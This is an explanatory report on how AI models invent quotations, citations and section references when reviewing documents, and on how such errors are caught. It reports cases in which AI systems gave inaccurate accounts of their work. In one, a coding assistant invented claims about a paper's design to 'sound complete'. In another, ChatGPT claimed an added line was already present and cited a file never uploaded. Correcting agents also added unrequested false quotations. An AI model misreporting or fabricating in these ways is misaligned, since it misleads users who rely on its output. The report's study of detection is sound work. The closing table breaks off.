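# Invented Quotations and Citations in AI Document Review, and Their Detection by Comparing Models

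## What counts as an invented quotation or citation

People use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to review contracts, policies, court filings and scientific papers. The models often support their comments with section numbers and quotations, some of which are false. A model may cite an appendix that the document does not have, or quote a sentence that nobody wrote. A person who relies on such a comment may try to fix a fault that was never there, or repeat words that the document's author never used.

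Several checks can catch these errors. A *verbatim check* uses ordinary software to search the source for the quoted words, with stated allowances for spacing, punctuation and marked omissions. In a *self-consistency check*, someone asks one model the same question several times and treats unstable answers as suspect. In a *cross-model contradiction check*, different models read the same document separately, and the person running the check flags statements on which the models contradict each other. Any of these checks can produce a *false alarm*, which is a true statement or real quotation flagged as wrong. How well a check works depends a good deal on the kind of error.

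### How a model writes a quotation

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses it as one. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

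The model's *context* is the text it works from, made up of the user's instructions, the document and the conversation so far. The context has a maximum length, and when a long file exceeds it, some systems replace part of the text with a summary. Apart from the context, the model has only what it learned from training on a very large body of other text, which is stored in its internal numbers.

A language model generates a quotation as it generates all other text, one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at a time. If the sentence is in the context, its words usually get very high probabilities, and the model reproduces it exactly. But nothing pastes the sentence in or checks the finished quotation against the file. If another word is more probable at some point, perhaps because it is the usual word in similar documents, the model can output that word instead. As Jeffrey Ehrlich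 (2026) writes in *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, an article for fellow lawyers, "Every output is a generation, not a transcription". Developers can work around this, for example by having the model output only sentence numbers and letting ordinary software insert the sentences, but a plain chatbot has no such safeguard.

Because a language model produces text one word at a time, quotation marks around its words don't guarantee that they match a source. Producing text this way does not by itself explain why the words are sometimes wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers do it too, and they attribute the errors to training and testing that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

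### Five errors and four questions

A citation usually has a *locator*, the part that gives the place to look, such as a section number, page or appendix letter. It may also have a quotation. *Support* is the relation that holds when the cited passage establishes the statement for which the writer cites it. With those terms, the errors are:

- *Fabrication*: attributing to a source words, a section or an appendix that it does not contain, or citing a source that does not exist.
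- *Misquotation*: presenting as exact words a passage that resembles real text but differs from it.
- *Wrong locator*: giving a real passage the wrong section, page or appendix.
- *Misreading*: reporting wrongly the meaning of text that is in the document.
- *False absence*: saying the document lacks something that it contains.

Four questions, asked in order, sort most statements into these kinds:

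1. Does the cited part exist?
2. Do the quoted words occur in the document?
3. Do they occur where the citation places them?
4. Do they support the statement?

A document's headings show whether it has an Appendix C, and a text search shows whether a quoted sentence occurs and where. Searching for the words is useful even when the cited part does not exist, because a model can attach an invented appendix letter to a real sentence. A search cannot settle whether a passage supports a statement, which is a matter of judgement, and errors in that judgement are misreadings.

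Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, use a similar staged design. They had models answer clinical questions from four medical guidelines, with a quotation after each claim. Software then tested whether each quotation occurred in the section that the model had cited. To decide whether the claim was fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted, they needed another language model as a judge. Two of the researchers also labelled 70 cases independently, to see whether people agree on such verdicts. Their agreement was 0.853 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but the verdicts are still opinions, unlike the software's check that a quotation occurs in the text.

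Their software test merges two of the four questions. A quotation passes only if it occurs in the cited section, so a real sentence with the wrong section number fails just as an invented one does. This is fine for scoring models but less useful to someone deciding what to do about a particular comment, because a wrong section number takes a minute to fix, while an invented sentence may invalidate the whole comment.

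A statement can go beyond the passage quoted to support it without misreading that passage. A misreading gives the passage a meaning it does not have. In one of the answers that Zhang and colleagues print, the model wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quoted passage gives the dose and the purpose but no starting week, which may well appear elsewhere in the guideline.

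The test is hard to apply to false absence, because a claim that something is missing usually has no locator or quotation to look up. The person checking has to search for the supposedly missing thing, which the document may call something else. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study in which scientists judged AI reviews of research papers, gives an example from a paper on air pollution. The AI reviewer wrote that the paper had not corrected a known bias in its climate models. The expert replied that the paper describes a calibration against observed data, with its own equation, over eight numbered lines. A search for "bias correction" could easily find nothing in a text that calls the step a calibration.

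### A worked example

Suppose a company has a policy on customer records, with Sections 1 to 6 and an Appendix A. The policy and the review of it are both made up for illustration. These are the sentences that matter:

- Section 3: "The company deletes customer records within 90 days of account closure, unless a legal hold applies."
- Section 4: "Managers may not export customer records without approval from the compliance team."
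- Section 5: "Staff must report a suspected breach to the security officer within 24 hours."
- Section 6: "The policy owner must review this policy biennially."
- Appendix A: "The General Counsel places and lifts legal holds."

A model reviews the policy and produces five statements, each of them wrong.

| Statement in the review | What the policy contains | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix C sets fines for late deletion. | No Appendix C, and no fines anywhere | Fabrication |
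| Under Section 5, "staff must immediately report any suspected breach to the security officer". | A similar sentence, with a 24-hour limit and no "immediately" | Misquotation |
| Section 2 provides that "Managers may not export customer records without approval from the compliance team." | This exact sentence, in Section 4 | Wrong locator |
| The owner must review the policy twice a year, since Section 6 has "must review this policy biennially". | These exact words, in Section 6, but "biennially" means every two years | Misreading |
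| The policy does not name anyone who can place a legal hold. | The General Counsel, in Appendix A | False absence |

A verbatim check would let the misreading through, because its quotation is exact and its section number is right. Only someone who knows the word "biennially" will see the problem. With the wrong locator, a reader who opens Section 2, finds nothing about exports and stops there may wrongly conclude that the model invented the sentence. To avoid that, reviewers have to search the whole document before calling the sentence a fabrication.

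Ehrlich sorts the errors he sees in AI-drafted legal briefs into four types, three of which fit the test. A citation of a court case that does not exist fails the existence check. An invented quotation from a real case fails when someone searches for the words, and a real case cited for a point it does not establish fails the support check. The fourth type, which he calls factual drift, is a change in a name, date or sum of money from one draft to the next. The test does not cover it because the altered details carry no citation, so it has to be found by comparing the drafts. He considers invented quotations the hardest errors to notice by reading, because the substance is right and the style matches the court's, but they are among the easiest to find with a text search.

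### Ellipses and paraphrases

Writers may shorten a quotation if they mark the gap, so a check needs a rule for ellipses. Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments all occur in the cited section in their original order. They ignore fragments shorter than ten characters and require at least two of the longer ones. The rule blocks a quotation that joins half a sentence from Section 5 to half a sentence from Section 4. It does not block this one, from the made-up policy:

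"Managers may ... export customer records"

Both fragments are in Section 4, in the right order, and both are long enough, so the quotation passes the search. But the only word missing between them is "not", and leaving it out reverses the rule, so the quotation fails at support. Because the words are real and an ellipsis marks the omission, the error is a misreading. If the model had dropped "not" without the ellipsis, it would be a misquotation.

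A paraphrase inside quotation marks is an error even when it is accurate, because readers take the marks to mean that the words are exact. For example, "Staff have a day to tell the security officer about a suspected breach" is a fair account of Section 5, but it misquotes the section if presented as a quotation. In a summary, paraphrase is acceptable. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied machine-written summaries of news articles, expressly did not count paraphrases as errors, or anything else that a reader could infer from the article.

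The line between misquotation and fabrication is partly a matter of convention. One workable rule is to call a quotation a misquotation if someone can point to the sentence it reworks, and a fabrication if no such sentence exists, even when it fairly summarizes several pages. By that rule, Ehrlich almost filed a fabrication, a sentence in quotation marks that accurately summed up a court's holding but that the court never wrote. He fixed it by deleting the quotation marks. Some cases will remain arguable. Kim and colleagues use a single category for AI reviews that misquote or fabricate a quotation, which avoids the question but also hides how many of the errors are copying mistakes.

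### What the model received

The test so far compares the review with the document, but the model may have received only part of the document or none of it. A statement that looks invented can then have another cause.

Files often go through text extraction first, which can lose scanned pages, tables and appendices. Suppose the company's policy did have an Appendix C, as a scanned page, and the extraction lost it. A model's statement that "the policy sets no fines" would then be wrong about the policy, even though it matches the extracted text the model was given. Conversely, if the model received images of the pages but the person checking searches the extracted text, a correct citation of Appendix C will look like a fabrication. Even carefully prepared sources can have this problem. Zhang and colleagues had a model transcribe the figures and tables in their guidelines into plain text, so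 in their test a quotation from a table has to match the transcription, even if the transcription differs from the printed table.

Invented content counts as fabrication even when the model received a bad input. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison made a PDF with one white page and one black page, turned the pages into images and asked GPT-4.1 mini to describe them. It described a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a cat. The full-sized GPT-4.1 correctly described two blank pages. So when extraction fails and returns nothing, one model may report an empty file while another may confidently review it. In that case, the quickest fix is to repair the extraction.

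Confusion between versions of a document causes similar trouble. Ehrlich warns that a model asked to review a new draft may instead comment on an earlier one from the same project. If last year's version of the policy had an Appendix C, the citation is out of date rather than invented. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by using only papers whose manuscript from before peer review was public, so that the AI reviewers worked on the same text as the human reviewers and not on a revised, published version.

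Before calling an error a fabrication, an investigator therefore needs to obtain everything that went into the reviewer's context, including older drafts and any summary that replaced part of the file, and run the same checks on it. If Appendix C is in neither the input nor the document, the model invented it. If it is in the input but not in the current document, someone supplied the wrong file or left an old one in the conversation. Both errors mislead the user, but a different model or a stricter prompt will not fix a wrong attachment.

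*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal way to distinguish these things. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for false output from a language model.) The person judging the output must specify a reference world *W*, which fixes what is true; a view *V*, the part of *W* that the model could observe; and a conflict policy *P*, which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. A truth function *T* then marks each claim *c* in the output as true, false or unknown. The output for an input *x* contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) is false for at least one claim. In a document review, *W* is the document and *V* is the text that reached the model, so examining the input means comparing *V* with *W*. *P* is the rule that the document overrides anything the model learned in training.

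Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination when the two differ. Liu and colleagues count any claim that is false in *W*, even if the model had no view of *W*. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares output with what the model had access to, in training or as input. In its example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, even though the 2024 Paris games have taken place. The paper calls this a factual error, not a hallucination. By the same reasoning, a model that faithfully reports last year's policy does not hallucinate. The *HalluLens* approach is better for finding out what went wrong, but a person acting on the review could still be misled by an error that it doesn't count as a hallucination.

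### The dispute over "hallucination"

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where software was praised for "hallucinating" plausible detail into a blurred image. Machine translation researchers then used it for output unconnected with the source sentence. For summaries, Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse information in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information that is not there.

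In the standard definitions, from Ji and colleagues, intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that gives the date as 2021 is intrinsic. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, is extrinsic, even though it might be true.

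Under that wording, misreading and false absence are intrinsic, and fabrication is mostly extrinsic. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) draws a similar contrast between misinterpretation and added detail, and notes that one output can contain both. Bang and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2022 survey, define the terms differently. They call output extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support in it, so the invented Appendix C changes from extrinsic to intrinsic. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) also ties extrinsic to the training data, and adds that the output must be factually wrong. Misquotation does not fit naturally into any of these schemes. When a quotation rewords a sentence but keeps its meaning, the only error is the use of quotation marks, because the rewording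 neither contradicts the source nor adds to it.

This matters when people compare error rates. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing definitions. For instance, Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts any plausible output with "fabricated or inaccurate information", which would cover all five errors in the worked example and many others.

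Mike Caulfield, who writes on digital literacy, complained in September 2025 that the term had become "nearly worthless". In a passage that Willison quotes, he recalls that it first meant claims made up from nothing, and objects that people now apply it to any error or imperfect summary. His example was a search tool that accurately summarised inaccurate web pages. Willison had faced the same objection in 2024, after he used the word for a Google summary announcing a film sequel that existed only on a fan-fiction site. He conceded that the model had summarised the page as it was meant to, but still applied the word to the system as a whole because Google had chosen to give the model that page.

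Others object to what the word "hallucination" implies. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2023) reproduced, argued that these models only ever hallucinate, and that people use the label only when the result is false. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares the behaviour to a student bluffing through an essay question, even inventing a historian, because training rewards lucky guesses and does not punish bad ones. Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues, as Hackaday reports, think "hallucination" wrongly suggests a mind that is trying to track the truth. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to whether it is true. These arguments concern what happens inside the model. The proposed replacements are no more useful than "hallucination" for checking a document, because each covers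 both an invented appendix and a misread adverb.

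## Recorded cases

In some published incidents, the model misquoted or misdescribed a document that it had been given or could open. In others, it wrote about court rulings, books or statutes from what it had learned in training. Giving the model the source can address errors of the second kind, but users need another remedy when the model already had the source.

### Cases where the model had the source

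One of the more fully documented recent cases comes from a paper about AI errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on financial questions whose evidence was scattered among irrelevant files and found, among other things, that the models tend to fail on the same questions. One of the six, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was also helping to prepare the paper through Claude Code, a program that lets a model open files and run commands on the user's computer.

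On September 3, 2026, the model gave Sánchez accurate tables of figures from the result files, together with these statements about the paper's design:

- It described a script called rebuild_paper1a_strong.py as the program that generated the questions requiring many linked look-ups. The script had a different purpose.
- It wrote that the paper had no test of such questions. By Sánchez's count, 24 of the 41 questions in the main test need four or five look-ups.
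- It ranked the attacks that a hostile reviewer might make, relying on a description of the panel of tested models that it had not checked.

Sánchez noticed inconsistencies in the model's account of the experiment, challenged them, and consulted the source documents instead of accepting the model's assurances. About fifty minutes after its first false statement, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." It added that the false claims were not errors of memory but "statements I invented to sound complete".

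The source documents show that the claims were false, but there is no comparable evidence for the explanation, which the model generated in the same way as the claims. Sánchez calls all three fabrications, though the statement that the paper lacked a test is strictly a false absence.

The model could have opened the files, but it may not have done so before describing them. In its admission, it mentioned a panel structure that it "hadn't verified", and Sánchez recorded the incident in a file whose name includes "read the doc before describing design". A model that works with tools can have access to a file without having the file's text in its context. The session was also very long, with a log of more than 7,000 lines. Sánchez followed recommended practice for long sessions and saw no sign that the length was to blame, but a record of what was in the context when the model wrote the claims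 would be stronger evidence. The transcript is available only to reviewers who ask for it, and Sánchez treats the case as a single observation that can't be used to estimate a rate.

Two posts on OpenAI's community forum describe worse behaviour, but each is a single user's report with no transcript that others could check. In *GPT inserted false content + invented source during editing task*, a user had asked ChatGPT-4o to edit a text and insert some reflections around the moment of a handshake. The model added a line of dialogue, then told the user that the line had already been in the document. When the user disputed this, the model cited a reference file that the user had never uploaded. After further questioning, it said that it had made up both the line and the file.

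The user thinks that the word "handshake" followed by a person's name led the model to fill in a familiar pattern from its training. That is possible, but the user could not test it. The post also mentions an active "strict verification mode", which was presumably a chat instruction rather than a feature that compared the output with the file.

A 2023 court case offers firmer evidence that a model can invent one thing to support another. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, describes *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six rulings that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers filed purported copies of the rulings after the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations. ChatGPT had also written these copies, which contained further false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Unlike the forum user's document,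 the rulings had never existed, so the model had no source to copy.

In the other forum report, *GPT hallucinating entire research studies*, a user uploaded a research study as a PDF and asked for an analysis. ChatGPT instead described a study that did not exist, including its methods, data and interpretation. The user had ChatGPT write instructions for itself to prevent this, but this did not work. A reply in the thread describes the model apologising, promising to do better and then carrying on as before.

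The thread predates the release of GPT-5 and doesn't show whether the model ever received the text of the PDF. If the extraction returned nothing, the case resembles Willison's test with blank pages. Another user in the thread reported that ChatGPT reads only the first four or five pages of a file and makes up the rest. That would be a partial version of the same fault, but this report is also one person's impression.

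In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica retracted a story over invented quotations. The story was about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent then apparently published an attack on him. The article quoted Shambaugh and linked to his blog, but Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* notes that the quotations were not in the blog post. Readers noticed, and Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Shambaugh also pointed out that he had never said the words.

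Ars Technica took the story down two days after publishing it. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and the site later dismissed the reporter. *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* relays the reporter's account that the mistake happened during an attempt to use an experimental tool based on Claude Code to "extract relevant verbatim source material". That account alone does not establish which model wrote the false sentences. Because the source was a public web page, anyone could have found the problem before publication by searching the page for the quoted words.

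### Cases where the model wrote from memory, or may have

Legal research tools fall between the two groups. Before the model answers, software searches a legal database and adds the most relevant texts to the model's context, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. In early 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters said this reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the AI tool for Westlaw, the company's legal database.

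In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims by putting more than 200 preregistered legal questions to three commercial legal tools and, for comparison, GPT-4. They reviewed the answers by hand. Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that supposedly made deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court could not excuse a late filing. The Supreme Court had held in 2004 that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional. GPT-4 invented an entire statutory provision.

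The researchers found these errors by checking the answers against the law. They did not challenge the tools about the errors, so the examples don't show whether either system would have withdrawn its claims.

The tools date from 2024, so their results don't show how often current ones fail. In the bankruptcy example, a system with a retrieval step still invented part of a real, easily available document. The search may have fetched the wrong text, or the model may have made the error. Magesh and colleagues suggest that, even with the right text, a model may follow a general rule that appeared very often in its training data over an exception in its context.

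The three legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool did so nearly twice as often as the other two. These figures cover more than invented text, because Magesh and colleagues count any false statement of law or fact and any false claim that a source supports a statement. In one of their examples, LexisNexis's tool applied a real abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

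In another case, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) about the system for penalising job seekers who miss their obligations. After the department published it in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited books and articles that did not exist. Accounting Times quotes his explanation: "I work in the area and I know my colleagues' work". One of the citations queried was to a 2021 book about Australia's welfare agency by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The version of the citation in a media enquiry released by DEWR includes a publisher and page numbers.

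The report also had a false judicial quotation. Deloitte attributed a passage beginning "The burden rests on the decision-maker" to "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato v Commonwealth*. The judge's name was Davies, and the case concerned an automated scheme that had wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. In a query of August 27, also in the correspondence that DEWR released, a journalist pointed out that the quotation does not appear in the judge's consent orders (orders that both sides have agreed to). The paragraph numbers made the quotation look as if it came from the text, but also made it easy to check.

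Deloitte removed the quotation from a revised version, which kept 127 of the original 141 sources. *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* says the new version disclosed the use of tools based on GPT-4o. Deloitte said it had used them to help assess whether the computer system's code matched the department's requirements. Compiling references is a different task, so the disclosure does not explain how the quotation arose or whether the model had the court's orders. TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* reports that Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its AU$440,000 contract. The public accounts describe how people responded to the errors, but not what the model wrote if anyone challenged it.

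Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) of Delaware's Court of Chancery recounted one case in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a July 1 order in a dispute over legal fees. The plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, and five days later the defendants' lawyers told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the text without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected brief.

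The correction deleted the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. For instance, the new brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries almost always share a financial stake with the organisations they serve. Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which is about spending company money for personal benefit. Ehrlich's invented quotation was an accurate summary, so deleting the marks was enough to fix it, but the sentence in *Leiske* failed the support test even without them.

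After the errors were discovered, the lawyer wrote in a January 29 letter that the cited authorities were real and supported the arguments. The lawyer also complained that the other side had gone to the court without discussing the errors first. Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations.

The court issued its final opinion on November 13. According to Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was testing Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, which had helped draft and condense the arguments. A junior lawyer and a paralegal were assigned to check the citations. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

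Perplexity searches the web, so it may have had some of the rulings in its context. In July, Will was still asking the lawyer to say who had entered the prompts and how the output had reached the brief. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether the tool misquoted rulings it had retrieved or made up the quotations without retrieving the rulings.

A similar partial correction occurred in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where a federal court in Oregon found in December 2025 that lawyers had removed fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that went with them. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, the court called this a cover-up. Both corrected filings would pass a check that tests only quotations and case names, which is a reason to run the support test again after anyone edits a flagged passage.

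### Inventions that other models found

People caught most of these errors, but in one account other models did. In *The Model-Generation Audit*, a blogger describes having GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 33 posts that Claude Code had written for the blog. The most common error, in about ten posts, was a quotation whose words were not in the source. One post quoted the US Copyright Office as requiring "a natural person exercising subjective judgment in the composition of a work". The reviewers could not find the phrase in anything the Office had published, though it roughly matched the Office's position.

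The software gathered facts before drafting each post, so the model did not always write from memory. The blogger concludes that a model can have the right fact in its context and still turn it into a false quotation.

In a separate error, a post stated that the investor Warren Buffett hires two investment banks, one to argue for a deal and one against it. In the letter to shareholders that the post relied on, Buffett had suggested this as a reform that was unlikely to happen, and admitted that he had never brought in a critic. When the blogger had AI agents correct the posts, the one assigned to this passage fixed the claim but added the words "and withhold your own opinion until hearing both" to the quotation, which are not in the letter. Another agent, told only to correct a citation, added a false sentence about cost savings in real use.

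The agents had received the reviews and a general instruction to fix the posts. A second review found 137 serious errors in 27 of the corrected posts. Most were old errors that the first review had missed, but the agents had introduced some. For the next round, the blogger gave the agents a list of specific changes and told them not to add facts or quotations.

This is one person's account of one blog, and parts of it are unclear. The blogger describes all three models as the review panel but elsewhere attributes the first review to Opus alone, so it is hard to know which model exposed which quotation. In the second review, GPT-5.4 raised about 95 issues and Opus raised ten. Some of GPT-5.4's issues were matters of taste, such as objecting to "roughly 20%" where the source had 20.4%, and the blogger's process downgraded many of them.

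The account supports the claim that a model can find an invented quotation in text that its human publisher had read and accepted. The models criticised finished posts and looked things up, so this was not a cross-model contradiction check.

The Copyright Office example also depends on the phrase appearing nowhere in the agency's publications, which is hard to establish across thousands of pages. If the reviewers missed a document that contained it, the finding was a false alarm. A Delaware court had an easier task in *An v. Archblock* in April 2025, when it suspected that a litigant had invented quotations. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) reports that the court searched Westlaw and found the words in no federal or state case there. Checking a quotation from a single contract or policy is easier still, because there is only one document to search.

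### Counting the court cases

Charlotin's database is the largest collection of incidents considered here. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. According to Vaquill AI, the total was 2,184 by October 10, including 1,492 in the United States.

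Charlotin separates invented cases from false quotations. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, lists the other categories as misrepresentations of real cases and reliance on overturned rulings. A single decision can have several entries. The record for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten items of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation. A researcher comparing the number of false quotations with the number of invented cases would therefore have to decide whether to count decisions or individual errors.

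Vaquill AI downloaded the data in October and counted the American entries by party, tool and penalty, but not by type of error. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) ranks the types of error in incidents up to mid-December 2025. Fabricated citations are the most common, and false quotations are also frequent.

That order may partly reflect how hard the errors are to find. A lawyer who looks up a nonexistent case discovers the problem at once, because the search returns nothing. A false quotation from a real case is harder to catch, because the case exists and the lawyer has to open the ruling and look for the words. Courts could easily be missing more false quotations than nonexistent cases, in which case the ranking understates how common false quotations are.

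The yearly totals have a similar weakness. Vaquill AI found 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October. The rise could reflect more errors, more lawyers using AI, or more judges and opponents checking citations. The data are no basis for ranking the models either. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about 57 of those and Claude in 14, which may only reflect how many lawyers use each one. Nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained no errors, or contained errors that no one challenged.

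The database is also limited evidence of how models review documents that the user has supplied, such as contracts. It mostly records false statements about the law, where the model may never have had the ruling it cited. Some entries do concern the papers in the case itself, such as one from Maine in 2023 that lists a misrepresented exhibit or submission.

The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. Rudge knew the literature, Shambaugh knew what he had said, and the defendants' lawyers in *Leiske* had every reason to read the other side's citations closely. Someone who asks a model to review a long, unfamiliar contract has no such advantage and may never notice a false comment. Incident lists also leave out correct quotations, and real ones that someone mistook for inventions. To estimate the rate of invention, researchers must choose a set of AI reviews before knowing what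 is in them, and then check every comment against the document.

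## Expert audits of AI document reviews

To check every comment in a set of AI reviews, researchers need people who know the subject and have time to read the documents. Kim and colleagues came closest to this with scientific papers. They had scientists rate whether each criticism in a fixed set of human and AI reviews was right, but didn't require them to check whether its quotations were real. Other audits cover AI answers about news and court documents, the references in AI reviews, and the faults that AI reviewers find in unaltered papers.

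### How often the criticisms were correct

Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours on 82 papers in their own subfields, from *Nature* and its sister journals. For each paper, the scientists read up to three of the journal's own reviews and one each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The team had split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms.

Each model could open the manuscript, supplementary files, figures and code, run programs and search the web. The team blocked the publisher's sites so that the models could not find the published paper or its reviews. The prompt was stricter than most users would write. It allowed at most five criticisms, required exact quotations as evidence, warned that experts would check the claims, and told the model to recheck its list for factual errors.

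A scientist first decided whether the main point of a criticism was correct and clearly stated, and chose "Not Correct" if there was even slight doubt. Averaged over papers, 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed, compared with 83.7% of Claude's and 81.9% of Gemini's. The human reviewer the scientist considered best on each paper scored 92.3%, and the one considered worst scored 79.1%. The gaps between the models and the worst human are small enough to be due to chance.

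Across the three models, 211 of 1,377 ratings (15%) were "Not Correct". Some criticisms have two ratings because a second scientist rated 27 of the papers. The 15% includes every other kind of mistake and points that were merely unclear, so it doesn't measure how often the models invented something. The rate of invention could also be higher than 15%, because a criticism with a correct main point can still contain an invented quotation.

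The verdicts are also less reliable than they look. Two scientists agreed on 87.6% of the AI criticisms they both rated, but when most criticisms are correct, two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47, compared with 0.853 for the verdicts on medical answers that Zhang and colleagues collected.

The ratings give little sign that inventions were concentrated among the points that only an AI reviewer raised. Scientists accepted 81.8% of those points and 84.4% of the AI criticisms that human reviewers also raised, a difference that could be chance.

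Human reviewers make false statements too. In *Sem-Detect* (2026), a paper on recognising AI-written peer reviews, a language model counted an average of 0.32 hallucinated claims per human review. Its averages for AI reviews ranged from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B. These results look better for AI than the scientists' ratings do, but they rely on a model's judgment and cover only factual hallucinations, not errors of assessment.

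### Claims that something is missing

The scientists could also leave comments, and 260 of these described a specific weakness of the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues sorted them into 16 categories. The two largest are about judgement, with 54 comments on the AI reviewer not knowing what was normal in the field and 46 on its unreasonable demands. For example, Claude called some ecological models weak because they explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in the data, but the ecologist thought 36% was impressive.

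False absence is the third-largest category, with 37 comments. It includes the air-quality example from the first section, in which Claude overlooked a calibration that corrects for a known bias in climate models. Claude had supported its criticism by quoting a sentence from the paper about the calculation of future concentrations.

The scientist did not dispute the quotation, and Kim and colleagues agree that climate models have this bias. The only false part was the claim that the paper ignored the bias, which a verbatim check would not have caught.

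Kim and colleagues blame such errors on the amount of material. A model reviewing a paper reads the manuscript, the supplement, code and web pages, and a detail such as the calibration can be lost when the software summarises earlier material to make room. The manuscripts averaged only 8,820 words, but one paper came with 8,285 code files. The explanation is plausible, but to confirm it for the air-quality paper, someone would have to check in the log whether a summary had already replaced the passage on calibration when Claude wrote its criticism.

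Some of the comments suggest other causes. Gemini wrote that a paper on an MRI scanner never described its imaging methods, and listed three methods sections on unrelated tests. According to the scientist, the Methods section opens with the imaging details but has no subheading for them, which is probably why the model missed them. On another paper, a scientist suspected that Gemini had never received the methods text.

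Two scientists commented on a criticism by GPT-5.2 that apparently concerned missing data files. One had downloaded an archive that contained all of them. The other found that the files were empty in the bundle supplied for the study, though the real ones were on GitHub, and thought the criticism referred to the empty files. If so, GPT-5.2 correctly described the faulty bundle it was given.

The total of 37 is approximate. It includes both of those comments, although they are about the same criticism, and some others that don't clearly describe a false absence, such as a remark that it doesn't matter whether a paper's code is on GitHub or GitLab. It leaves out a complaint that an AI reviewer had overlooked the error bars in a figure, which falls under misread figures.

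*PremiseCheck* (2026), a paper on fact-checking review comments, illustrates its task with the same kind of error, in which a reviewer complains that a paper lacks a comparison with an existing method when the paper includes one. It also warns that earlier collections of rated reviews, including the one from Kim and colleagues, label factual errors inconsistently or not at all.

### Invented quotations

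Kim and colleagues put five comments in a category called "AI misquotes or fabricates a verbatim quote". The comments are short, and most describe something else.

| AI reviewer | The scientist's comment | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | The reviewer quoted the author incorrectly, then said the author's claims were wrong | Misquotation |
| GPT-5.2 | "I could not find CuTe in both main text and supplementary information." | Possible fabrication |
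| Gemini 3.0 Pro | The reviewer compared sentences about different parts of the process | Misreading |
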